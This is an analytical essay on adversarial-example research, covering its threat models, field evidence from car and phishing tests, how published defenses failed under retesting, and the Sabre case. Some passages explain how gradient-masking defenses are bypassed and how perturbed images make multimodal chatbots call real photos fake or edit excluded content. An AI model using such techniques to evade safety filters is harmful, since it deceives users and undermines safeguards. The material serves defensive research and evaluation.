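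All five announcements say briefly that the grant supports research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety", and all five list the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. They don't spell out how more robust classifiers would reduce those risks. The foundation probably wasn't justifying the grants by the threat of people altering photographs, since Catherine Olsson, an investigator on at least four of the grants, had already distinguished unsolved research problems from real-world threats in *Unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*.

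The grants show that a funder motivated by catastrophic risk thought mainstream robustness research was worth supporting. They can't have made the field mainstream, because it was already large by 2021. We also can't infer from them what the recipients thought about advanced AI, since a professor can accept money without sharing the funder's reasons for giving it.

### Whether safety was outside the mainstream at all

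The precedent argument depends on the premise that safety was once outside the mainstream and had to be brought in. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) question that premise in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They think people have come to equate AI safety too closely with existential risk. In their view, this excludes researchers who care about safety for other reasons and misleads the public about the field. It may also turn people who doubt the predictions of catastrophe against safety measures in general.

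To find out what safety research covers, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work. A paper had to include an AI term, a form of "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term connected with a system's life cycle, such as "train" or "deploy". The search, which closed on November 1, 2023, found 2,666 papers. Following citations from 11 influential papers added 117 more. After screening titles and abstracts and reading the remaining papers in full, they kept 383. They dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motivation or applied only to one narrow domain.

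Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk, building on a scheme from DeepMind. Noise and outliers, such as mislabeled training data, formed the largest group. Adversarial attacks came sixth. Undesirable behavior came last, and included papers on agents that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, as well as the few papers directly about existential risk. They also mapped which terms often appear together in titles and abstracts. Adversarial attacks and defenses formed one of the four clusters, which suggests they are a distinct line of research within safety.

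The breadth Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found partly reflects their search. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, so the search was bound to return work on classifiers that tolerate bad labels. Requiring a safety motivation removed some irrelevant papers, but it depended on the reviewers' judgment. The review also omits most preprints and all discussion on forums such as LessWrong, where much of the writing about catastrophic risk appears. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these omissions. Their review therefore establishes that a good deal of safety research has other motives, but not what share of all safety research that is.

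By the time the search closed, Carlini's list had thousands of papers, far more than the 383 that the review kept across all eight risks. This is partly because the databases leave out many preprints, and probably also because many people working on adversarial examples never described their work as safety research.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want a definition of safety broad enough to include all this work, and say they don't mean to diminish existential risk. On their definition, adversarial examples didn't bring safety into the mainstream, because mainstream researchers were already working on it. This definition makes cooperation easier, but it also makes the precedent much less interesting to someone who wants to know how a particular, unpopular worry could gain acceptance.

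### Accepting the problem without the concern

One objection to the precedent argument is that a researcher can accept the technical problem and still think that worrying about superintelligence is silly. In his lecture, Goodfellow gives many reasons to study adversarial examples that have nothing to do with catastrophe, such as that the work might make systems more secure, help models learn from data with few labels, or shed light on human perception. He called the standard game the "drosophila" of the field, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their agenda so that researchers who dismiss worries about superintelligence could use it too, so its readers' interest in robustness reveals very little about their views on existential risk.

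A defender of the precedent can answer that motives don't matter, which is true as long as the mainstream and safety versions of the problem have the same solution. In that case, a reliable defense will protect a learned reward function whether or not its inventor ever worried about reward functions. But if the solutions differ, motives affect which version people work on. A researcher who wants a high score on CIFAR-10 has no reason to care that a robot's choices don't fit inside an ℓp ball. The 2021 plea for broader definitions suggests that, eight years after the discovery of adversarial examples, most of the field was still working on the benchmark version.

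By then, some safety researchers had concluded that adversarial robustness did not need more of their effort. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR AI, notes that the problem had received a great deal of attention "but with only modest progress". It favors alignment methods that would still work if the models remained vulnerable, partly because few people were developing such methods. This division of work makes sense if mainstream researchers are covering robustness, but it also assumes that safety plans shouldn't count on the mainstream's defenses.

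The larger concern eventually became respectable, though adversarial examples may have had little to do with it. *AGI Safety*, a talk published by FAR AI, contrasts a time when AI researchers risked being written off by their colleagues for mentioning AGI with a later time when many of the most powerful AI companies were openly trying to build it. The change came as AI systems improved, which probably explains it better than a decade of papers on altered images. Working on adversarial examples may have made some researchers more willing to take the concern seriously, but showing that would require evidence of how individual researchers changed their minds, which counts of papers and grants can't provide.

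## The objection that the threat models were unrealistic

Researchers who proposed defenses often justified them as security work. Some wrote that small perturbations were a "major security concern in real-world applications" of neural networks. In July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues collected such statements and judged the defenses as security work, asking what real attacker they would stop. They concluded that most defense papers had studied "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern". Goodfellow, one of the five authors, had helped set up the main toy game four years earlier. The group exempted older research on spam, malware and network intrusion, as well as papers that studied small perturbations for reasons other than security.

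### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit, which they called the attacker's action space.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person could detect | No convincing real case |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
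| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks like a real input to a person | A banned visitor gets past face recognition while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or function | A spammer delivers an advertisement, or a criminal delivers working malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief unlocks a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

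An attacker limited to perturbations has to start from an input that somebody else picked, but a spammer can write the whole message from scratch. Even an attacker who starts from a given input may not need to hide the changes. People watching a pirated boxing match want to see the fight and will put up with odd cropping or a wide border, so the pirate can alter the video noticeably.

Gilmer and colleagues then compared these cases with the research. They counted well over fifty recent papers that used what they called the standard rules, under which the attacker gets a random test input and can change it only within an ℓp ball. The closest match in the table is the indistinguishable perturbation. They looked for a real product, service or system where an attacker would have to keep the change indistinguishable, but found no compelling example. Attackers often benefit from subtlety because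 it lets them deny what they did or continue longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a more visible one or start from a different input. A defense that treats subtlety as a hard limit is therefore tested only against attackers who obey it. Two years later, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) still found it unclear how the standard threat model applied to vision models in actual use.

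### Stop signs, malware and faces

The most common motivating example was a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car would miss it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it over. Either method works in any light, from any angle and against any model, whereas a subtle perturbation takes machine learning expertise and may fail on the model in the car. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. The best-known demonstration used plainly visible stickers rather than a subtle perturbation.

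This argument is convincing when the attacker wants one crash soon. It is less convincing when the attacker wants the effect to last, because somebody will probably report a fallen sign, while an altered sign that people can still read might stay up for months. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety sometimes helps, but not that the attacker needs it.

The malware example fits the standard rules even less well. Under those rules, the attacker would take a randomly chosen malicious program and make a few small changes to the features that the detector measures. Real malware authors write whatever code achieves their goal, and they consider the detector's features only when that helps them. Two defense papers nevertheless assumed that attackers could make only small changes.

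For face recognition, researchers imagined an attacker who wears special glasses to impersonate somebody on an approved list. If a guard is also checking faces, the glasses are a poor choice because the attacker still looks nothing like the approved person, whereas a good disguise would fool both the guard and the computer. If there is no guard, the attacker has no reason to be subtle. Proposed attacks involving license plates and bank checks have a similar weakness, since a person may review the image later and correct the machine's mistake.

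### Why ℓp distance is a poor measure of what people see

Even if an attacker had to avoid detection, the ℓp ball would be a poor description of what they could do. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting an image by one pixel, which people hardly notice but which is usually a large change in any ℓp norm.

A simple case shows why. Take a CIFAR-10 image whose left half is black and right half is white, with values from 0 to 1. Shifting it sideways moves the boundary by one column, so 32 pixels flip from one extreme to the other, which is 96 color values. In the ℓ∞ norm the size of this change is 1, about 32 times the usual limit of 8/255. The straight-line (ℓ2) distance can be compared with that of an attack that changes all 3,072 values by the full 8/255:

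$$\sqrt{96}\times 1\approx 9.8\qquad\text{against}\qquad\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 1.7$$

So the standard ball excludes a change that almost nobody would see. Enlarging the ball doesn't solve the problem, because some images can look untouched while others at the same distance from the original are obviously damaged.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested what happens when the attacker only has to preserve the content. They used the MNIST model that Mądry and colleagues had trained, which was the best defense available and had survived many attempts to break it within its ball. When they altered only the background and left the digit readable, the model's accuracy fell to zero. Any ball big enough to include these changes would also include images of other digits, so no choice of epsilon could have covered this attack. They also drew a random line across each image, without using any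 knowledge of the model, and typically found an error within six tries. The model's failure was unsurprising, since it had been trained only for small ℓ∞ changes, but it shows that a high score inside the ball is little evidence of robustness to attackers who can leave it.

### When a defense makes matters worse

An attacker can also succeed without a perturbation, by submitting ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog, found many of its errors this way, presumably without any expertise in machine learning. Many defenses increase the error rate on ordinary inputs, which makes this attack easier.

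Whether a defense is worth its cost therefore depends on how often attackers show up. On CIFAR-10, the leaderboard's most robust model gets 93.6% of ordinary images right and 75.3% of attacked ones, against 99.5% and, let us assume, none for the best ordinary classifier. If attackers supply a fraction $q$ of all inputs, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when

$$93.6(1-q)+75.3q>99.5(1-q)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad q>\frac{5.9}{5.9+75.3}\approx 7.3\%$$

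Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison from 2018, in which one defense was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. These thresholds weight all mistakes equally. If a successful attack does far more damage than an ordinary error, the defense is worth using at a much lower rate of attack.

Goodfellow disagreed with part of this argument, as the paper notes. He thought the number of errors matters less for security than how easy they are to find, whether different models share them and whether an attacker can repeat them. The fast gradient sign method finds an error near almost any image in a single step, which makes those errors unusually easy to exploit. He also thought it unrealistic to assume either that attackers never appear or that they always do.

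### What attackers and companies do

Gilmer and colleagues described their scenarios as sketches, and none was a study of actual attacks. Later researchers looked for evidence from practice.

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organizations for *Adversarial Machine Learning*, and asked which attack on machine learning would hurt each organization most. Poisoning of the training data got ten votes, theft of the model six, adversarial examples two, and physical adversarial examples, such as altered signs, none. (The votes for all attacks add up to 29, so at least one count is off.) One security analyst was more worried about ordinary malware and phishing, and said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". These answers are weak evidence about the real danger, because only five of the organizations said they had a working knowledge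 of the subject. None of the organizations seems to have made cars or drones, which may explain why physical attacks got no votes.

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing pages, fake websites that trick people into giving away passwords. In July 2022 the system sent human experts about 9,000 pages that it could not classify confidently. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The team looked closely at a small number of the others, and the screenshots released with the paper include 100 pages that the team classed as evasive. The phishers had used decades-old tricks such as blurred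 logos and misspelled words.

The title overstates the evidence. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the work, they asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)". A database of reported incidents can't include attacks that nobody noticed. The phishing sample has a similar gap, because it contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A successful gradient attack could have made the detector classify a page as safe with high confidence, and then no expert would have looked at it. Even so, nobody seems to have found a clear counterexample in network security. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intruders, still cited Apruzzese and colleagues for the point that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients.

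Real attackers do target machine learning by other means. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, found cases of evasion and poisoning. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes two fraudsters in China who used fake faces to pass a face recognition check and then issued false tax invoices through a shell company. That attack fits the broad definition of an adversarial example, but it didn't involve a small perturbation of a random test image.

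The gap exists partly because researchers usually attack a model in isolation. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block bulk activity, such as rapid repeated attempts, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system also delays its response, so spammers can't easily learn from each attempt. The team found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, only three stated any cost in money, and none counted the attacker's own time.

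### How much access outsiders have

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry and asked each what outsiders could see or change in one of their projects. In 4.1% of cases, an outsider could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it, as a white-box attack requires. In 34.6%, an outsider could submit inputs, whether or not they could obtain the model. Both figures may be too low, because about a quarter of respondents left out at least one of the relevant answers.

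The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could make. Most black-box attacks (those made without seeing inside the model) in the papers Grosse and colleagues compared needed between 100 and 1,000. Only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range, but about 24% allowed more than 1,000 queries or set no limit, and an attack that needs a few hundred queries also works where more are allowed. Grosse and colleagues therefore reject the simplest form of the objection. All six kinds of attack they studied were possible somewhere in their sample, although researchers tended to give the attacker too much access.

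Eykholt and colleagues give an example of a threat model this generous to the attacker. A 2023 paper proposed an attack in which a nurse or doctor looks at a patient's file without permission and hides this from the hospital's detector. The attacker needed inside knowledge of the detector, which hospital IT staff might have but a nurse would not. A weaker version of the attack still required knowledge of roughly 30% of the week's record requests, or nearly 25,000. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor working seven days a week would see about 140. Two of these four researchers had earlier worked on the stop sign attack, so the criticism comes partly from people who had written such papers.

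### Testing sign attacks on commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gave the stop sign example a large practical test. The team borrowed or rented four recent car models from popular brands and drove them past real signs on an empty rooftop parking structure. They reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a car. These attacks were the most likely to succeed because each had already fooled models other than the one it was built for.

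The team tested each car on stop signs, 25 mph speed limit signs, or both, depending on which it could recognize, and repeated each test three times. The cars recognized the unaltered signs every time. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The other two worked on every run, both against the same car's stop sign detection. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. One attack that had fooled an unidentified commercial car in its original paper failed against all four cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had also reported consistent success against a commercial system, but the new tests suggest that such results are weak evidence about other cars.

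Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation and found that three of the four cars keep detected signs in memory. They placed a sign in a car's view for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove on. The car still acted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. In a simplified version with $n$ independent moments and a success rate of $p$ at each, the chance of hiding the sign is $p^n$. An attack that works 90% of the time would hide a sign for ten moments in a row only 35% of the time. The memory makes it easier to trick a car into detecting a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough.

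Memory can't be the whole explanation, because all six attacks on the car without this memory failed, and the only car that the attacks fooled had it. The tests were also limited to sunny afternoons, a speed of 5 mph and three runs per combination. But they support the claim by Gilmer and colleagues that an attack on a research model may not carry over to a product. The evidence is stronger because the stickers were visible, which gave the attackers more freedom than the standard rules allow. The two attacks that worked every time are still a safety problem for owners of the car they fooled.

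### Necessary but not sufficient

Defenders of the standard rules can accept this evidence and still argue that any secure model must withstand small perturbations. An attacker who is free to make large changes can also make small ones. If $B$ is the set of inputs in the ball and $S$ is a larger set that a realistic attacker could submit, then

$$B\subseteq S\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \max_{x'\in S}L(x',y)\;\ge\;\max_{x'\in B}L(x',y)$$

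Because the larger set contains the ball, its worst case is at least as bad. A model that fails under the standard rules therefore also fails against a less restricted attacker with the same knowledge. Gilmer and colleagues accept that the larger set contains the ball, since a change that nobody can see necessarily preserves an image's content.

The argument covers only attackers "with the same knowledge." A white-box attacker may find a perturbation that fools the model but that someone without the model would never find, and the survey by Grosse and colleagues suggests that outsiders rarely have the model. The argument also doesn't cover the system around the model, which can be reasonably safe even when the model is fragile. Eykholt and colleagues added a monitor to detect suspiciously similar queries, and it caught 93 of 100 white-box attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model.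 An attacker who suspected the monitor could get past it, but needed more queries and had to guess how it worked.

Even where the condition is necessary, it doesn't follow that researchers should work on it first. Gilmer and colleagues use the same reasoning to recommend starting with random content-preserving changes. A model that resists an attacker who can choose any such change must also resist random ones, and error rates on random changes are much easier to measure reliably. The MNIST result also shows that a model can do very well on one necessary condition and still have zero accuracy against a slightly freer attacker. Progress inside the ball helps security only if it carries over to attacks outside the ball or if someone also solves the rest of the problem.

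### An unsolved problem without an attacker

Catherine Olsson offered a different defense in 2019 by distinguishing real-world threat models, which describe what an actual attacker might do, from unsolved research problems. Nobody knows how to build a classifier that reliably resists even tiny, exactly specified changes to its input, which shows that a certain kind of failure exists whether or not any criminal ever exploits it. On this view, the stop sign is only an illustration, so it doesn't matter whether anyone would bother to perturb one.

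Olsson added that the adversary need not be a person. A company that tests thousands of inputs and keeps whichever get the most clicks can find a model's mistakes without meaning to, much as the cleaning robot could find errors in its own reward.

This is a good reason to study the phenomenon, and it is compatible with the 2018 critique. Gilmer and colleagues suggested presenting such work as a contribution to machine learning instead of security, and Goodfellow defended it as basic research that might help security later. Olsson thought experts usually understood the distinction and journalists and policymakers often missed it. But the security claims that Gilmer and colleagues quoted came from research papers, so the experts had at least contributed to the confusion. An existence proof justifies only some of the literature. Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that the failure existed,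 so another defense that slightly raises the score on CIFAR-10 needs a different justification, such as what it teaches us about why networks fail.

### Later cases where the change must go unnoticed

Gilmer and colleagues wrote that they had found no compelling case "at the time of writing" but allowed that one might appear. Tools that protect artists' work are a good candidate. Glaze, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2023, slightly alters a digital artwork so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong style. This is close to the indistinguishable case, because the artist has to start from a particular picture and a visible change would spoil it. The match is imperfect because artists can choose a stronger, more visible setting for more protection, and because Glaze works by corrupting training data, whereas the standard rules concern a model that has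 already been trained.

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) agree that adversarial examples had "largely remained an academic curiosity" for over a decade, but think that chatbots able to interpret images have changed this. People now ask these chatbots whether a photograph is genuine or which product to buy. An attacker can alter an image so that the chatbot sees something else and confidently gives the person a misleading answer. The attack works only if the person doesn't notice the change, because they have to believe that the chatbot is looking at the same picture.

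The team tested models that were current in the spring of 2026, using only well-known techniques and without access to the models' weights. The perturbation limit for most images was 8/255, the same as in the standard CIFAR-10 game. In one test, the team altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events, including the moon landing, and asked six models whether the events were real. The share of answers that wrongly called an event fake ranged from 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for a Gemini model. In another test, the team showed four models 90 altered photographs of celebrities. The models failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases, and named the attacker's chosen person in 22% to 54%. The team also got models to recommend inferior products and to edit pictures that their safety rules should have excluded.

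These results weaken the objection considerably, but the attacks still fit the standard rules only loosely. The attacker chooses the image, and viewers usually have no original to compare it with, so the altered image mostly has to be what Gilmer and colleagues call non-suspicious, which is easier than being indistinguishable. Zhang and colleagues admit that attentive users could notice some of the changes, especially in pictures with prominent text, which needed perturbations four times as large, but they argue that fooling some users may be enough. When the goal is to evade a content filter, recipients are supposed to recognize the forbidden content, so the attacker only has to fool the machine. The team carried out all of these attacks itself and doesn't report any by real adversaries.

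Robust accuracy would also understate this threat, because the attacker can test several altered images privately and publish only one that works. If a defense stopped 95% of attempts and the attempts were independent, an attacker who prepared 20 images would have a 64% chance of at least one succeeding.

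## The objection that defenses were not properly tested

Someone who accepts the standard rules as a good research problem can still object to how researchers tested their solutions. A defense built to withstand changes inside the ℓp ball should at least work there. When other researchers retested published defenses with better attacks, most of those defenses failed.

### Why a failed attack proves little

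Researchers can score an ordinary classifier on a fixed set of test images. In a robustness test, an attack produces the images, so the score depends on the attack as well as the classifier. Carlini's *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* shows both tests in a few lines of code, which differ only in that the robustness test first passes the images through an attack function. Most mistakes in a machine learning experiment make the model look worse, which gives its developer a reason to look for them, but a mistake in the attack makes the defense look better.

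An attack and a proof set limits on opposite sides of the true value:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}$$

Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right, but 80 of those 90 have an adversarial example within the allowed perturbation size. Its true robust accuracy is 10%. An attack that finds adversarial examples for only 20 of the 80 gives a score of 70%, and that score alone doesn't distinguish this classifier from one that really is 70% robust.

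Certificates give the lower limit on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no input in the ball around an image changes the model's answer, so the share of images that are both correctly classified and certified can't exceed the model's true robust accuracy. Schwinn and colleagues recommend using attacks and certificates together to estimate robustness.

Most defenses come without certificates, so their designers still have to show that no attack works. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one that does.

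### Obfuscated gradients

In principle, defenses should have been easy to test, because gradient descent, the method used to train a neural network, can also be used to find its errors. Carlini said in a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, that this had surprised him, because security researchers can't use gradient descent to find bugs in ordinary software. But the attacker needs a useful gradient, and many defenses removed it without removing the errors. Athalye and colleagues called this flaw obfuscated gradients.

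Thermometer encoding, a 2018 defense that Goodfellow helped design, is a good example. Its designers thought that networks were too linear, so they replaced each pixel value with a row of ten digits that fills up with ones as the value rises, like a thermometer. A value of 0.13 becomes two ones followed by eight zeros. Raising it to 0.14 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient for that pixel is zero and PGD has no direction in which to move it. But an attacker can still change what the network receives. Pushing a pixel from 0.18 past 0.2 is within the usual limit of 8/255, and it changes the third digit to one.

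Athalye and colleagues got past such defenses by computing the model's output exactly and approximating only the gradient. Suppose a defense first cleans the image with a function $g$, which changes it very little, and then classifies the result with a network $f$. If $g$ has no usable gradient, the attacker computes the gradient as if $g$ did nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\;\approx\;\nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

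Each step is slightly wrong, but after enough steps the attack usually reaches an adversarial example. Other defenses make random changes to the image, which makes a single gradient unreliable, so the attacker averages gradients over many random draws. A third group runs the image through such a long chain of computations that the gradient explodes or shrinks to almost nothing. Athalye and colleagues attacked these defenses by rewriting the problem in different variables.

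Researchers can often spot obfuscated gradients by checking whether a stronger attack does worse than a weaker one. Extra power can't reduce the best result available to an attacker, because an attacker who has the model's weights can ignore them, and one who is allowed 100 steps can stop after one. If a one-step attack beats an iterated one, or a black-box attack beats a white-box one, the stronger attack has missed adversarial examples that exist.

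Another check is to remove the limit on the perturbation, after which every attack should succeed. For images, a limit of $\varepsilon=0.5$ on a scale from 0 to 1 is enough, because the attacker can turn every picture the same plain gray, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. Athalye and colleagues warn that these signs may not reveal every case.

### Three rounds of retesting

By 2017, several groups had given up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) retested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose any. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was in use. Carlini and Wagner then used full knowledge of how each detector worked to design an attack against it.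 Against these attacks, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

One of the ten defenses looked excellent until Carlini and Wagner attacked it directly. Its designers had trained a digit classifier to put adversarial examples into an extra, eleventh class. It caught 98.5% of the adversarial digits that Carlini and Wagner had built against the original classifier. But when they attacked the eleven-class model, they succeeded every time, with perturbations only 10% larger on average.

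Test results also depended on the attacker's loss function. To beat a separate detector, the attacker has to fool both the classifier and the detector, and so has to combine the two goals in one loss function. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious loss function often made a defense look much stronger than it was, so a researcher could make an honest attempt to break a defense and still overestimate it.

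Athalye and colleagues retested the methods from all nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, including one that proposed a detection method rather than a full defense. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially. They reduced thermometer encoding to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when it was used without the adversarial training that its designers also recommended.

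The designers did test their defenses, and most of the papers gave about half their space to testing, according to Carlini's slides. The two methods that held up were both forms of adversarial training, and they did so only in the sense that the claims made for them were accurate. Under attack, Mądry and colleagues' model kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the other kept 15% against perturbations about half as large.

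Earlier critics had asked for defenses to be tested with adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for the particular defense. According to Tramèr and colleagues, hardly any defense papers used them in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did in 2020. To find out whether this improvement had produced defenses that worked, Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They got past every one, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a baseline model without the defense.

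The attacks that broke these defenses needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defenses. One common mistake in those papers was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense without adjusting it to the new one. Another was to maximize a loss that didn't track the attack's success, so even a perfect search could have ended at an image the model still classified correctly. Several designers combined their defense with adversarial training and got less robustness than adversarial training gives alone.

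Carlini had expected defenses to have "undeniably" improved. He was most worried that papers now argued at length that their defenses did not obfuscate gradients, when they did.

The three projects covered 32 defenses, and only the claims for the two forms of adversarial training held up. This is not an estimate of how often published defenses fail, because Tramèr and colleagues chose papers that illustrated different ideas. They did, however, choose the papers before knowing the results, and they reported every result. The 2018 project comes closest to a fair sample, because it covered every eligible paper at one conference.

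Carlini also took part in all three projects, but readers can check the findings without trusting him, because all three teams released their code. Of the thirteen groups behind the 2020 defenses, twelve agreed that the attacks worked and one did not reply.

### One character in Sabre

In the 2024 talk, Carlini played a recording of himself breaking a defense published that year at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference. The model classified 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. When he ran the designers' own attack on a subset of the images, accuracy rose to 100%. He reasoned that if following the gradient in one direction raised accuracy, reversing it should lower accuracy. He changed one character in the code to reverse the direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

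Carlini did not name the defense, but it was almost certainly Sabre, by Alec Diallo and Paul Patras. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes a break of Sabre, and the conference, the rise to 100% and the reversal by a single minus sign all match. The final accuracy differs, at 4%, but a different subset of images could explain that. Sabre filters an image before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. Diallo and Patras reported that attacks on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=8/255$ succeeded only 11% of the time.

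The minus sign was the last of four breaks. Each time Carlini defeated the code, Diallo and Patras released a new version.

| Version of the code | What misled the attack | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A crude estimate replaced a gradient that was already usable | Removed the estimate | 0% |
| Second | A new rounding step had a gradient that pointed the wrong way | Added an estimate for that step | 0% |
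| Third | A different rounding step had a gradient of zero | Skipped the step while building the attack | 0% |
| Fourth | The gradient again seemed to point the wrong way, for unknown reasons | Added a minus sign | 4% |

So a one-line change broke the code that first accompanied the paper, but the one-character change did not. Athalye and colleagues had invented the crude estimate in that code to defeat obfuscated gradients, but Sabre's filter already had a good gradient, so using it there weakened the attack.

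Reviewers could have noticed a problem without running any code. Diallo and Patras reported about 93% accuracy at $\varepsilon=0.5$, where an attacker can turn every image gray. On a set of speech recordings, the model scored 84% without an attack and 96% under one. Carlini gave GPT-4 a published checklist and a screenshot of the paper, pointed it to the relevant part, and asked for one cause for concern. Its answer included both problems.

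Diallo and Patras replied that Sabre filters noisier inputs more heavily, which can leave an attacked input cleaner than an ordinary one. They had interpreted "adaptive attack" as choosing the best of several existing attacks for each input, and had left attacks designed specifically for Sabre to future work. On the gray images, they accepted the theory but said that it "does not guarantee that any attack method would find such perturbations". That is true, but it abandons the claim that Sabre is robust, because a test in which the attack misses an existing perturbation measures a weakness of the attack.

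### The results that have held up

A few bad papers would matter less if the best work were advancing quickly, and some of Carlini's listeners had told him to judge the field by that progress. The most useful tool for measuring it is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020. Its four attacks need no tuning by the user, so a designer can't weaken them by choosing poor settings, and one of them doesn't use gradients. In a large comparison, AutoAttack gave almost every defense a lower robustness score than its original paper had reported.

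RobustBench, the leaderboard built on AutoAttack, restricts entries to keep out defenses that only block the attacker's gradient. Bunzel counted 98 models from 2018 to 2024 on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list.

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model, so it doesn't replace adaptive attacks. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from attacks that outsiders design for a particular model. This probably explains why Bunzel ranks the model at 75.28% first, while *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues first. Both rankings can be right if an outside attack has lowered the score of Bunzel's top model. The Bartoldson model's 74% at $\varepsilon=8/255$ is therefore the safer figure for the leaderboard's best verified result.

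Carlini showed his audience a graph of the best scores over time. The best score rose from 46% in 2017 to 66% in October 2020. Progress up to then looked roughly linear, and at the same rate the score would have reached about 90% by 2024. Instead, it reached 71% in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Carlini called this a plateau, which is a little harsh, but the 8-point gain after October 2020 was less than half the earlier gain of 20 points.

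Further gains also require a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train their best model. Reaching the robustness they estimate for people through scale alone would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end graphics processors. They matched the previous record with 20% less training compute by choosing model and dataset size efficiently, but a saving of that size makes little difference to a 3,000-year calculation.

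Even the best CIFAR-10 model, with 74% accuracy under attack, gets roughly one attacked image in four wrong. Carlini's slides compare machine learning's standards with those of cryptography, a comparison he credits to David Evans. Cryptographers want an attacker's chance of success to be about $2^{-128}$, and they call a system broken if someone raises that to $2^{-127}$. Machine learning researchers have been satisfied when an attacker succeeds about half the time, and have called a defense broken only when the attacker always succeeds.

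Certified defenses avoid the problem of weak attacks. The calculation is easy for the linear cat classifier described earlier: an attacker can lower its score by at most 9.6, so every cat image that scores above 9.6 has a certificate. For a deep network, one method calculates the range of values each neuron could take from the ranges in the previous layer, but the ranges soon become too wide. For example, suppose two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between −1 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but a calculation that treats them separately shows only that it lies between −2 and 2. As a result, many safe images get no certificate.

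Other methods are more exact or handle larger networks, but Schwinn and colleagues report that most certification methods either could not scale to large datasets or added a lot of computation. There is also still a wide gap between what certificates can prove and what attacks can find. Certificates have therefore not replaced attacks as the usual measure of robustness.

### Whether the field corrected itself

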